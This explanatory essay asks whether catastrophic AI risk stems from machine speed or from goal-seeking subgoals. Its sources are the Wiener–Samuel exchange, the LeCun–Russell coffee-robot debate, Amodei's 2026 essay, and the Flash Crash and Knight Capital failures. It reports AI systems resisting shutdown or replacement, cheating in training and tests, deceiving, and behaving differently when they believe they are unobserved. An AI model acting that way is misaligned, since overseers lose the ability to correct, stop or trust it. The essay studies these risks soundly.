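# Speed, Goals and Catastrophic Risk from Advanced AI

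## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating a letter, planning a route or writing software. Some researchers think more advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over the future. A stock market crash or a stolen database is much less severe, though a small failure can show how a large one might unfold.

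People who accept that advanced AI poses a catastrophic risk disagree about where the risk comes from. Some think AI is only a faster problem-solver with no aims of its own, and that the danger is its speed, which leaves people too little time to correct what goes wrong. Others think a capable system working on almost any task will seek resources, access and its own continued operation because these help with the task, without needing emotion or malice. Slower systems or quicker alarms would remove most of the danger if speed were its only source. But if the danger comes from what a capable system does to finish its task, even a slow system could work against the people trying to stop it.

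AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists "competent non-aligned agents" and "loss of control via speed" as separate arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (a risk to humanity's survival or its whole future). The list names four writers who have discussed the argument from agents favourably and only one, Joe Carlsmith, for the argument from speed. It also warns that the ten arguments do not always describe independent scenarios, so one disaster could involve both non-aligned agents and loss of control via speed.

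A process can be fast or slow, with or without a goal, and all four combinations occur in everyday life. An oil fire in a kitchen is fast and has no goal; the flames may reach the curtains before the cook finds the lid. Damp in a wall also has no goal, but it spreads slowly enough that the owner has years to call a builder. Software that buys up concert tickets for a tout pursues a goal and takes the seats within seconds. A developer who sets out to own a whole street and buys one house at a time over twenty years pursues a goal slowly.

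The damp and the developer work at about the same pace but call for different precautions, because only the developer looks for ways round attempts to stop him. A developer whose planning application fails will appeal, hire a better lawyer or bid for the next plot, and may have kept the earlier purchases quiet so that nobody would object in time.

### Faster, more numerous, better

A speed advantage means doing the same thinking or acting as a person in less time. A quality advantage means reaching answers or plans that a person would not reach however long they had. The distinction follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides minds far beyond the human level into three forms. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence could do what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists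 of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks they can divide up and complete in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. The summary compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

The collective form matters for AI because software is easy to copy, but adding copies does not always speed up the work. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would. People who divide up work also have to spend time communicating.

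Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, had already drawn a similar line between "weak superhumanity", which is human-level thought at a higher speed, and a "strong" kind that would be more than faster human thought. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of it would produce any human insight. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) raised a different objection, that running more processors in parallel can always increase speed, and that this makes it hard to relate speed itself to any advance in intelligence.

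A quality advantage is more than a very large speed advantage. A person with enough paper and patience could carry out every step of any computer program by hand, but following a method is different from finding one. A clerk who worked through a chess program's instructions for a century would arrive at the program's move, but would not have thought of it, and without the instructions might never do so. Still, the two advantages may not stay separate for long. Bostrom distinguishes what each form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly, and he thinks each form could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind could spend its extra time designing a better one.

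### Whose goal it is

A final goal is an outcome that a system tries to bring about for its own sake, regardless of who set the goal. A pocket calculator has no final goal. It turns an input into an output, and if someone removes the battery halfway through a sum, nothing in the device works to finish the sum another way.

A satellite navigation program has a goal in a modest sense. People gave it the goal of finding the quickest route to an address, and if a road closes, it finds another. It is an optimiser, a system that searches among possible actions or plans for those that score best on some criterion, in this case travel time. The criterion may differ from what its makers wanted. If they wanted sensible routes but told the program only to save minutes, they gave it a misspecified objective. The program may then send lorries down a lane beside a school without any intent to endanger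 children, because its score doesn't include their safety.

An independent goal is a final goal that nobody gave the system or meant it to have. Suppose a company trains a program to answer customers' questions and later discovers that the program steers conversations to avoid being replaced by a newer version, even when this doesn't help the customers. If the program sought its own survival for no further purpose, survival would be an independent goal.

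Real systems are harder to sort than these examples. Developers make most AI models by repeatedly adjusting them towards the behaviour they want, rather than by writing in goals line by line. As AI Impacts points out, they do not understand the mechanisms that result, so they have to test whether a trained system has exactly the goal they intended. The word "goal" is also loose. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* raises the objection to the usual argument for AI risk that "goal-directedness" covers several ideas, and that the kind commercial pressure favours may not be the kind that makes a system dangerous.

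The claim about subgoals, however, does not depend on an AI system having independent goals. An instrumental subgoal, such as getting money, gaining access or staying switched on, is pursued only because it helps achieve another goal. Suppose a firm asks an AI system to reserve forty hotel rooms at the lowest price. The system needs a login and a payment card, and it has to keep running until the last booking goes through. The firm didn't list these as aims, and the system need not value any of them for their own sake.

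Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental subgoals. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that achieving certain subgoals raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents, though not necessarily all, are likely to pursue them. Bostrom objected to calling these subgoals "drives" because the word suggests a felt urge. He observed that people with very different aims file tax returns, though hardly any of them have a drive to do so, because failing to file brings trouble that would interfere with those aims.

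None of this depends on where the final goal came from. Bostrom's argument applies even to agents whose programmers gave them exactly the goal they intended. An AI system with no independent goals may therefore still form subgoals. But many systems with a goal form no worrying subgoals. The navigation program, for example, can only propose routes, so it cannot acquire money or prevent its own deletion.

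Openings of that sort are much more common for agents. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task, rather than only answering questions. What it can do depends on its surroundings as well as its ability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world, and "permissions" to mean what people have authorised it to do with them. The hotel-booking agent might have access to a working payment card (an affordance) but be authorised to spend only 5,000 pounds with it (a permission).

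### Four meanings of speed

"Speed" is as slippery a word as "goal". The fullest statement of the speed argument, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), allows for four versions of it:

- AI systems may act much faster than the people whose work they take over.
- New AI systems may arrive much faster than earlier technologies of similar impact did.
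- AI systems may produce other new technologies, weapons for example, much faster than people have produced comparable ones.
- Technological change may alter society much faster than it used to.

Only the first of these is a speed advantage in the sense defined above. The others concern the pace of events that people and machines bring about together, and a person can accept one while rejecting the rest. The timescales also differ. A circuit breaker that halts an automated process within a second is useful against machines that act too fast, but it doesn't help a parliament that needs three years to pass a law about systems that companies replace every few months. Carlsmith's concern, which AI Impacts quotes, involves the longer timescale. He worries that if little calendar time separates the first serious warnings from highly capable agents, research and policy will have little time to take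 the warnings into account.

Whichever clock applies, a fast process is dangerous only in relation to how fast people can answer it.

### The response-time condition

Response time is the time people need to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry it out. The point of no return is the moment after which a harm can no longer be stopped or undone. People can avoid a harm only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to the point of no return.*

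Stopping a car illustrates the condition. Drivers in Britain learn that stopping distance has two parts. The thinking distance is how far the car travels before the driver presses the brake, and the braking distance is how far it travels afterwards. At 30 mph, these are 9 and 14 metres, or 23 in all, according to the official table in The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026).

Now suppose a fallen tree blocks the road 40 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve. At 30 mph (13.4 metres a second), the point of no return is 14 metres before the tree, because a driver who has not braked by then will hit it. The car covers the 26 metres to that point in about 1.9 seconds. In that time the driver must notice the tree, decide to brake and move a foot to the pedal. The same calculation for other speeds gives the following.

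| Speed | Braking distance | Road left before the point of no return | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 6 m | 34 m | 3.8 s |
| 30 mph | 14 m | 26 m | 1.9 s |
| 40 mph | 24 m | 16 m | 0.9 s |
| 50 mph | 38 m | 2 m | 0.1 s |
| 60 mph | 55 m | none | already past |

When a tree comes into view 40 metres ahead, a driver going 40 mph has less than a quarter as much time to react as one going 20 mph. The car covers the road twice as fast and needs four times the distance to brake, so the driver must start braking farther from the tree. At 60 mph, the braking distance is more than 40 metres, so the car hits the tree however quickly the driver reacts.

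The other side of the inequality is less certain than official figures suggest. The road safety charity Brake reports that the Highway Code, the official British guide for road users, assumes an alert driver responds in 0.67 seconds. The transport research organisation TRL put the average at 1.5 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds would stop 6 metres short of the tree from 30 mph, but from 40 mph would hit it at about 27 mph. Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong* attributes the short official figure to convenience, because it makes the thinking distance in feet equal to the speed in miles per hour. The article notes that Canada uses 2.5 seconds, and a driver that slow would hit the tree even from 30 mph.

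AI Impacts uses stopping distances to illustrate the speed argument because better brakes help only so far. Even if the brakes stopped the car instantly, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond at 70 mph would travel 47 metres before braking and hit the tree. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* advises drivers to choose a speed that lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear, which gives them time to respond before they know what the hazard will be.

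Engineers apply the same condition to chemical plants. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) estimate the time available to respond by dividing the gap between the alarm reading and the equipment's design limit by the rate at which the reading changes. In one of their examples, a compressor alarm sounds at 80°C and the limit is 120°C. Operators would have 40 minutes if the temperature rose by one degree a minute, but only four if it rose by ten. The industry guidance they cite recommends giving operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect a problem, understand it, decide and act. For the faults they simulated in a distillation column, the time available was well below that minimum, and they concluded that an alarm with a human operator could not count as an effective safeguard. Such cases call for an automatic shutdown.

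A driver can see the tree, and a plant engineer can look up the design limit, but with advanced AI, people may not know where the point of no return lies until they have passed it. Speed reduces the time available before that point, which is the right-hand side of the condition. A system pursuing a goal could also increase the time people need to notice the danger and stop it, which is the left-hand side, by concealing what it is doing or interfering with the means they would use to stop it.

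## The 1960 exchange between Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel

The argument that machines are dangerous because they are fast is much older than today's AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) compared people in charge of automatic machines to a driver whose car may hit a wall before he can react. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He gave the article as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published it in May 1960.

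Wiener disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. Many people took this to mean that a machine always stays under its maker's control and that its maker can interrupt it at any time. Wiener thought they were wrong even about machines no more intelligent than their makers.

Wiener argued that machines act much faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of work, so a machine can surpass people at a task without surpassing their intelligence. People may in principle be able to understand everything the machine does, but understanding takes time, possibly years. If the machine finishes the task first, their criticism comes too late to matter. To prevent a disaster, people's understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance.

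On the response-time condition, Wiener worried mainly about the time people need to notice a problem. He pointed out that a working off switch is not enough if nobody has the information they need to know when to use it. He compared such people to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he receives no signals about the position of his body.

### The checkers machine and the bottle factory

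Wiener's evidence came from machines that played checkers (draughts). The simplest kind scores every possible move, using fixed weights for factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, and plays the highest-scoring move. A learning machine also pauses occasionally to review the record of past games and calculate which weights best fit the games that ended in a win.

Suppose the weights are 3 for each piece won and 1 for each free move. A capture that wins one piece but loses four free moves scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the machine instead plays a quiet move that scores 0. If it then halves the weight on free moves based on its record, the same capture scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the machine makes it, although nobody chose that change in its style of play.

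Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers-playing machines were markedly better than the people who had programmed them. He concluded that they had escaped the fully effective control of their makers. "Escaped" is a strong word for a program that could only play checkers and was rather clumsy in the endgame. Its goal of winning came from the programmer, and anyone could have switched it off mid-game. But people find it hard to control a machine when they cannot predict what it will do, and the programmer could no longer predict this program's moves.

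Wiener's other example was a bottle factory that its owner programs for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is far longer than a driver's second and a half, and nothing in the factory would prevent him from stopping the line at any time. He is at risk because he learns about the unsold stock too late, and because the program maximises bottles made when he wanted bottles sold. A slower factory with the same objective could ruin him too, as long as it still made more than he sold.

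Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old tales, which grants wishes too literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener feared that a machine trained on war games might likewise sacrifice national survival to win on points.

On the last page, Wiener wrote that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He called the difference in time scales one of the chief causes of danger, but the danger he feared required both speed and a wrong purpose, because people would have time to turn off a slow machine and little to correct in one with the right purpose. *Science* readers who remembered only the car would have missed the argument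 about purpose, while *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, mentions only the difficulty of getting the purpose right.

Wiener said much less about a slow machine that works to avoid being turned off. He came closest in a passage on slavery, where he wrote that a slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He expected the same conflict with machines as they improved, though he did not explain how a machine would come to disobey.

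### Samuel's "subsidiary intentions"

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the company's checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. In his view, the intentions it seems to have are those its programmer specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". He added that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

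Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions derived from these" is close to a definition of instrumental subgoals. A checkers program told only to win may give up a piece now to capture two later. Samuel therefore accepted that a machine can pursue goals nobody listed, provided they follow from one that somebody did list. He did not argue for instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with different goals would end up pursuing the same subgoals, such as survival or acquiring resources.

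Samuel's safeguard was that the machine derives its subsidiary intentions by following rules the programmer wrote. This is reassuring only if the programmer can foresee the rules' results. Whoever first wrote down the rules of long division had seen hardly any of the answers they determine. Samuel wrote the rule by which his program adjusted its weights, but the program could surprise him. The safeguard is weaker for modern AI systems because developers train them rather than write most of their rules.

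Samuel's remark about genies also misses Wiener's point. The magic in the tales does harm because it carries out a wish exactly as spoken, and a machine with no will of its own would do the same.

Twenty years later, Samuel had not changed his mind. Samuel (1981) reviewed a 1952 paper by Wiener and contrasted its level-headedness with what he called Wiener's later, "almost paranoid" obsession with the dangers of automation. He granted that computers were a million times faster than the brain, but he still agreed with Wiener's 1952 statement that the danger lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will.

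Writing a program that maximises the number of bottles is a human shortcoming of this kind, so Wiener could have kept that position in 1960. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he again blamed people, saying that the danger of computers getting the upper hand was essentially one of "intellectual laziness". The two men agreed that machines had no will but disagreed about how much harm human mistakes could do once a machine carried them out. A million-fold speed advantage would seem to leave people less time to correct those mistakes, and Samuel did not explain in his comments why it wouldn't.

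### Does a will to survive have to evolve?

Samuel simply asserted that machines have no will. More recent writers have argued that AI systems lack a will to survive because that will is a product of evolution, and AI systems did not evolve. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes this argument in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, whose title refers to the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its crew when they decide to disconnect it. Animals that made no effort to stay alive generally left fewer descendants, so self-preservation came to underlie almost everything else they do. Boudry thinks people see themselves in the machine and wrongly expect it to have the same drive.

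Natural selection could still act on AI systems. Dan Hendrycks argued that it will, and that it will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development so far looks more like the breeding of domestic animals, because people decide which systems to keep and favour the friendly and obedient ones.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related argument, which Boudry quotes in the full essay for Human Progress. Pinker writes that no law requires intelligent agents to become "ruthless conquistadors", and jokes that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect. If people can be intelligent without wishing to dominate, there is no reason to assume that an intelligent machine would wish to. But this counterexample only refutes the claim that intelligent agents *must* seek power.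 Boudry adds in a footnote that women still want to survive and won't let others tamper with their goals, and the same two traits would make an AI system hard to switch off.

Boudry's best example is a chess program, which chooses moves that help it win. No chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. He argues that the goals people give AI systems should be conditional in the same way, applying only while the system is running and always subject to further instructions. Designers could also set the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

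A chess program, however, can no more resist shutdown than a navigation program can. An agent that can read its operators' email and run commands on their computers may be able to learn of a planned shutdown and resist it. The zero-reward clause is sensible, but developers can't simply type it into a trained system. They have to get the system to behave that way. Boudry's claim is also narrower than that of Samuel, who said that a machine cannot have a will. Boudry says only that a properly designed machine need not develop a drive to survive. He calls today's agents a "hot mess" that should not have unrestricted access to anyone's bank account, and he would probably ban AI systems that copy themselves, because those could evolve in the wild.

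In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry wrote that Darwinian selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures, whereas instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He is right about selection, but a system that never evolved could still try to survive if that goal can also arise as a means to some other end.

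### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, debated this in public in September 2019. LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, objected. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed.

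Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions one after another and collects rewards. The agent is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches the human off.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off before delivery is *p*. A robot that leaves the human alone has an expected value of 1 − *p*, and a robot that presses the button has an expected value of 1. Pressing carries no penalty, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is above zero, even though the model includes no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

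Zador objected that in real life people would retaliate if the robot pressed. If they then stop the robot with probability *q*, pressing is worth 1 − *q*, and the robot should press only if *q* is smaller than *p*. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 5%, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 and pressing only 0.95. LeCun preferred to change the objective. If harming a person subtracts 10 from the robot's reward, pressing is worth at most −9.

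Russell replied that they were changing the problem and then complaining that the answer was different. In the model he had defined, the robot presses the button without needing the emotions that LeCun and Zador said nobody would build in. Zador had also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and leave the humans alone. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

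Russell's model proves that resistance *can* follow from a harmless goal. It doesn't tell anyone how often this would happen in real systems. TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, thought both sides had missed the question they should have been debating, which was how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a system learns to seek it. (TurnTrout is the pen name of the AI researcher Alex Turner.)

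LeCun's main case did not depend on denying that subgoals exist. He said that he understood the argument and thought it relevant only in a world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them objectives without safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people, he wrote, but nobody leaves out the brakes. He gave several further reasons:

- The robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
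- People can add new terms to an objective when they discover bad behaviour, as they do with laws.
- Even a very intelligent machine is open to physical attack, and a virus needs no intelligence to kill a person.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power.
- Subgoals are weaker motives than built-in drives, since orangutans are intelligent and do not try to dominate.

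The first is correct, but a robot can do harm before it delivers the coffee, and many tasks take much longer than fetching coffee. Adding new terms is the most important of these safeguards because it would work against mistakes that nobody had foreseen. LeCun gave the example of his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

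Russell said this proved his point. Facebook's system was not very intelligent, but it reached billions of people for hours every day, and its makers had given it the wrong objective. LeCun saw an ordinary case of a company finding and fixing a problem. Both readings fit the facts, since people do give powerful systems bad objectives, but in this case they had years to notice and the software did nothing to stop them changing it. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, shared Wiener's concern with time. He observed that mistakes do more harm as systems become more powerful, and that this may leave little time or warning to react.

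LeCun also said that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, because developers trained each system in advance to carry out a task it could not depart from. AI agents have made that argument out of date. By January 2026, the evaluator METR had estimated that one of Anthropic's models could complete tasks that take people about four hours, with 50% reliability, and newer models can complete much longer tasks.

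### Amodei's position in 2026

That estimate appears in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei. As the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, he has close experience of the subject and a commercial interest in it. He describes two opposite positions on whether AI systems might turn against people, and rejects both.

According to the optimists Amodei has in mind, this cannot happen because developers train AI systems to do what people ask. They argue that a robot vacuum cleaner does not start murdering people because it has no source for such an impulse. This is Samuel's view with training in place of programming. Amodei answers that AI systems have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests, and that training them is more like growing something than building it. In a footnote, he names LeCun as someone he understands to hold the optimistic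 view. That view fits LeCun's remark about horns better than it fits his 2019 argument, which relied on safeguards and quick correction.

According to Amodei, pessimists think powerful AI will inevitably seek power. They argue that a model trained on many kinds of task will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will then apply that lesson in the real world. Amodei calls this a vague argument about incentives that people have mistaken for proof. It assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal and works out its means purely from that goal. But Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the text they learn from, and later training seems mostly to select among these characters. That training can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so it doesn't have to work out every means for itself.

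Some readers complained that Amodei had caricatured the pessimists, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* called that accusation false. The position Amodei rejects is stronger than Bostrom's, which allowed for exceptions.

Amodei then defends what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimistic position. AI models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and in a very capable model the combination could threaten humanity. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction or take a moral idea to a murderous extreme. He considers the risk real, though he does not think such an outcome is inevitable, or even probable from first principles.

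One of his examples comes from an experiment in Anthropic's real training environments. The company told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, concluded that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling the model to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the company understand its training environments. Claude could then cheat without concluding that it was bad.

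Amodei takes a middle position on how likely the danger is, but he is further from Samuel than Russell is on where it comes from. Russell's coffee robot fits Samuel's description, because it disables the human only as a means to the goal its programmer gave it. Claude's "bad person" behaviour does not fit, because nobody specified it and it served no goal anybody had set. It is closer to an independent goal, although changing the instructions was enough to remove it.

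The essay is also relevant to two of LeCun's safeguards. Amodei doubts that good AI systems could always hold bad ones in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the models may fail together. The other safeguard, correcting bad behaviour, works only if developers see that behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it was not being tested. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so a fault that testing misses could do great damage before anyone noticed.

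## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Software did much of the trading, and it had no goals beyond the instructions people had given it. The Flash Crash is therefore a good test of the argument from speed.

Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Their account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. An investor who fears a fall can keep their shares and sell E-minis, which pay the seller if the index drops.

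### From the sell order to the pause

By 2:30 p.m., worries about Greece's debts had already pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5%, and the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. The market was losing liquidity, so a large seller would find it harder to sell without pushing the price down.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash* names as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to hedge shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

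High-frequency trading firms were among the first buyers. Their software buys and sells within fractions of a second, earns a tiny margin on each trade and avoids holding much for long. The firms built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the fund's program was also selling. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

The firms were also trading heavily with one another, and the fund's program counted those trades as volume. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 9,000 in the next. If the firms then traded contracts back and forth until volume reached 200,000 a minute, the program would sell 18,000, even though no new buyer had entered the market.

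In the last seconds of the fall, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7% in those 15 seconds, and the orders waiting to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, stopped trading in them for five seconds. The exchange had installed this safeguard to interrupt chains of automatic sell orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to climb. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its 75,000 contracts after the worst of the fall was over.

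A separate crisis in individual shares began at about the time of the pause. Many firms had programmed their trading software to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. Some firms then resumed trading at much worse prices, and others stayed out. As a result, orders to sell at any price were matched with "stub quotes", offers to buy for as little as a cent that dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for a cent, and a few other shares sold for $100,000.

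By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. In the preceding 20 minutes, people had made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed that evening to cancel all these trades. The main indexes closed about 3% down on the day.

### What the fast traders did

The regulators' report encouraged the idea that one careless order had crashed the market. CME Group, the exchange's owner, disputed this. In a passage quoted by the finance blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the fund was selling. It called the orders legitimate and said that market sentiment was already clear well before they arrived.

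CME Group had an interest in defending its customer and its market, but its figures weaken the claim that the crash had a single cause. The recovery also weakens that claim, because the program was still selling while prices rose. The order did its damage in a market that was already short of buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, also said in his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* that no one factor was responsible.

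There was also some deliberate cheating. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel, both on the day of the crash and on other days. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed, but he intended the deception and his software only carried it out.

High-frequency trading firms were also suspected of causing the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records of every E-mini transaction to compare 6 May with the three days before it. A 2011 version of the paper concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash but worsened the volatility by how they responded to the selling. The 2014 version says they contributed by "demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". For example, when a price is about to fall, a fast firm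 can sell to the last buyers at the old price, leaving slower traders to deal at the new one.

In the abstract of the final version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the high-frequency firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Their software had not malfunctioned, and it traded on 6 May much as it had on the three quieter days before. This behaviour had been harmless while the market had plenty of buyers, but it made the crash worse once there were few.

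### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 an incomplete software update nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician failed to update one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

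The missed server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The code split a large order into small ones, and it had once counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the old code. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the update accidentally reactivated this code, which kept sending orders because it no longer stopped when an order was complete.

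In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares in 154 companies, a rate of nearly 1,500 trades a second. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one trade every ten seconds, would have made 270 trades in that time. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Its staff had more warning than those figures suggest. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

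The technicians then looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, and those servers began making the same error as the eighth. Investors rescued the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco (Finextra, *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*).

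### Swings too short for anyone to see

Both of these failures lasted long enough for people to watch them happen. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched for much shorter ones in share prices from 2006 to 2011, recorded to the millisecond. They counted a crash or spike when a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all within 1.5 seconds. They first reported the work in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), and in the version published in 2013 they reported 18,520 crashes and spikes.

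They found that behaviour changed abruptly in crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950, and argued that only machines take part in events that short. For comparison, they cited an estimate that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in check.

The count shows that the swings were too fast for anyone to step in while they were happening, but not that speed caused them. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared such swings in the US market across different years and found that liquidity plays a dominant role in how they arise. A fast order moves the price a long way mainly when few other orders are waiting, as was the case for the E-mini on 6 May.

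### Why the damage stayed small

As for the response-time condition, the fund's owners had 13 minutes to act, since their program had been running that long when the exchange paused trading and they could have cancelled it at any moment. But the steep part of the fall took only four and a half minutes, and anyone who first recognized the danger during the "hot potato" trading had only seconds. The guidance for chemical plants recommends at least 20 minutes to deal with an alarm.

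The exchange's software could detect the fall and stop trading at once, without waiting for a person to decide, because its engineers had defined in advance what would count as an emergency. According to CME Group (2010), the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders and so supply the liquidity the market needed. It lasted five seconds, which was too short for people to confer but long enough for other software to place new orders and for some people at a screen to act.

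Not every kind of pause helps. Each firm that stopped its own trading in individual shares acted prudently, but together they removed most of the remaining buyers, and the prices of those shares fell much further than the E-mini's. The exchange's pause stopped both buyers and sellers. Regulators soon applied the same principle to individual shares, introducing circuit breakers that stopped trading in a share on every US exchange for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five.

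Cancelling trades helped in a different way, by delaying the point at which they became irreversible. A sale at one cent would normally have been final within a moment, but the exchanges had until the evening to undo it. They applied a cut-off, however, and somebody who sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back. Knight fared worse still, because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks concerned and the firm bore the losses on the rest.

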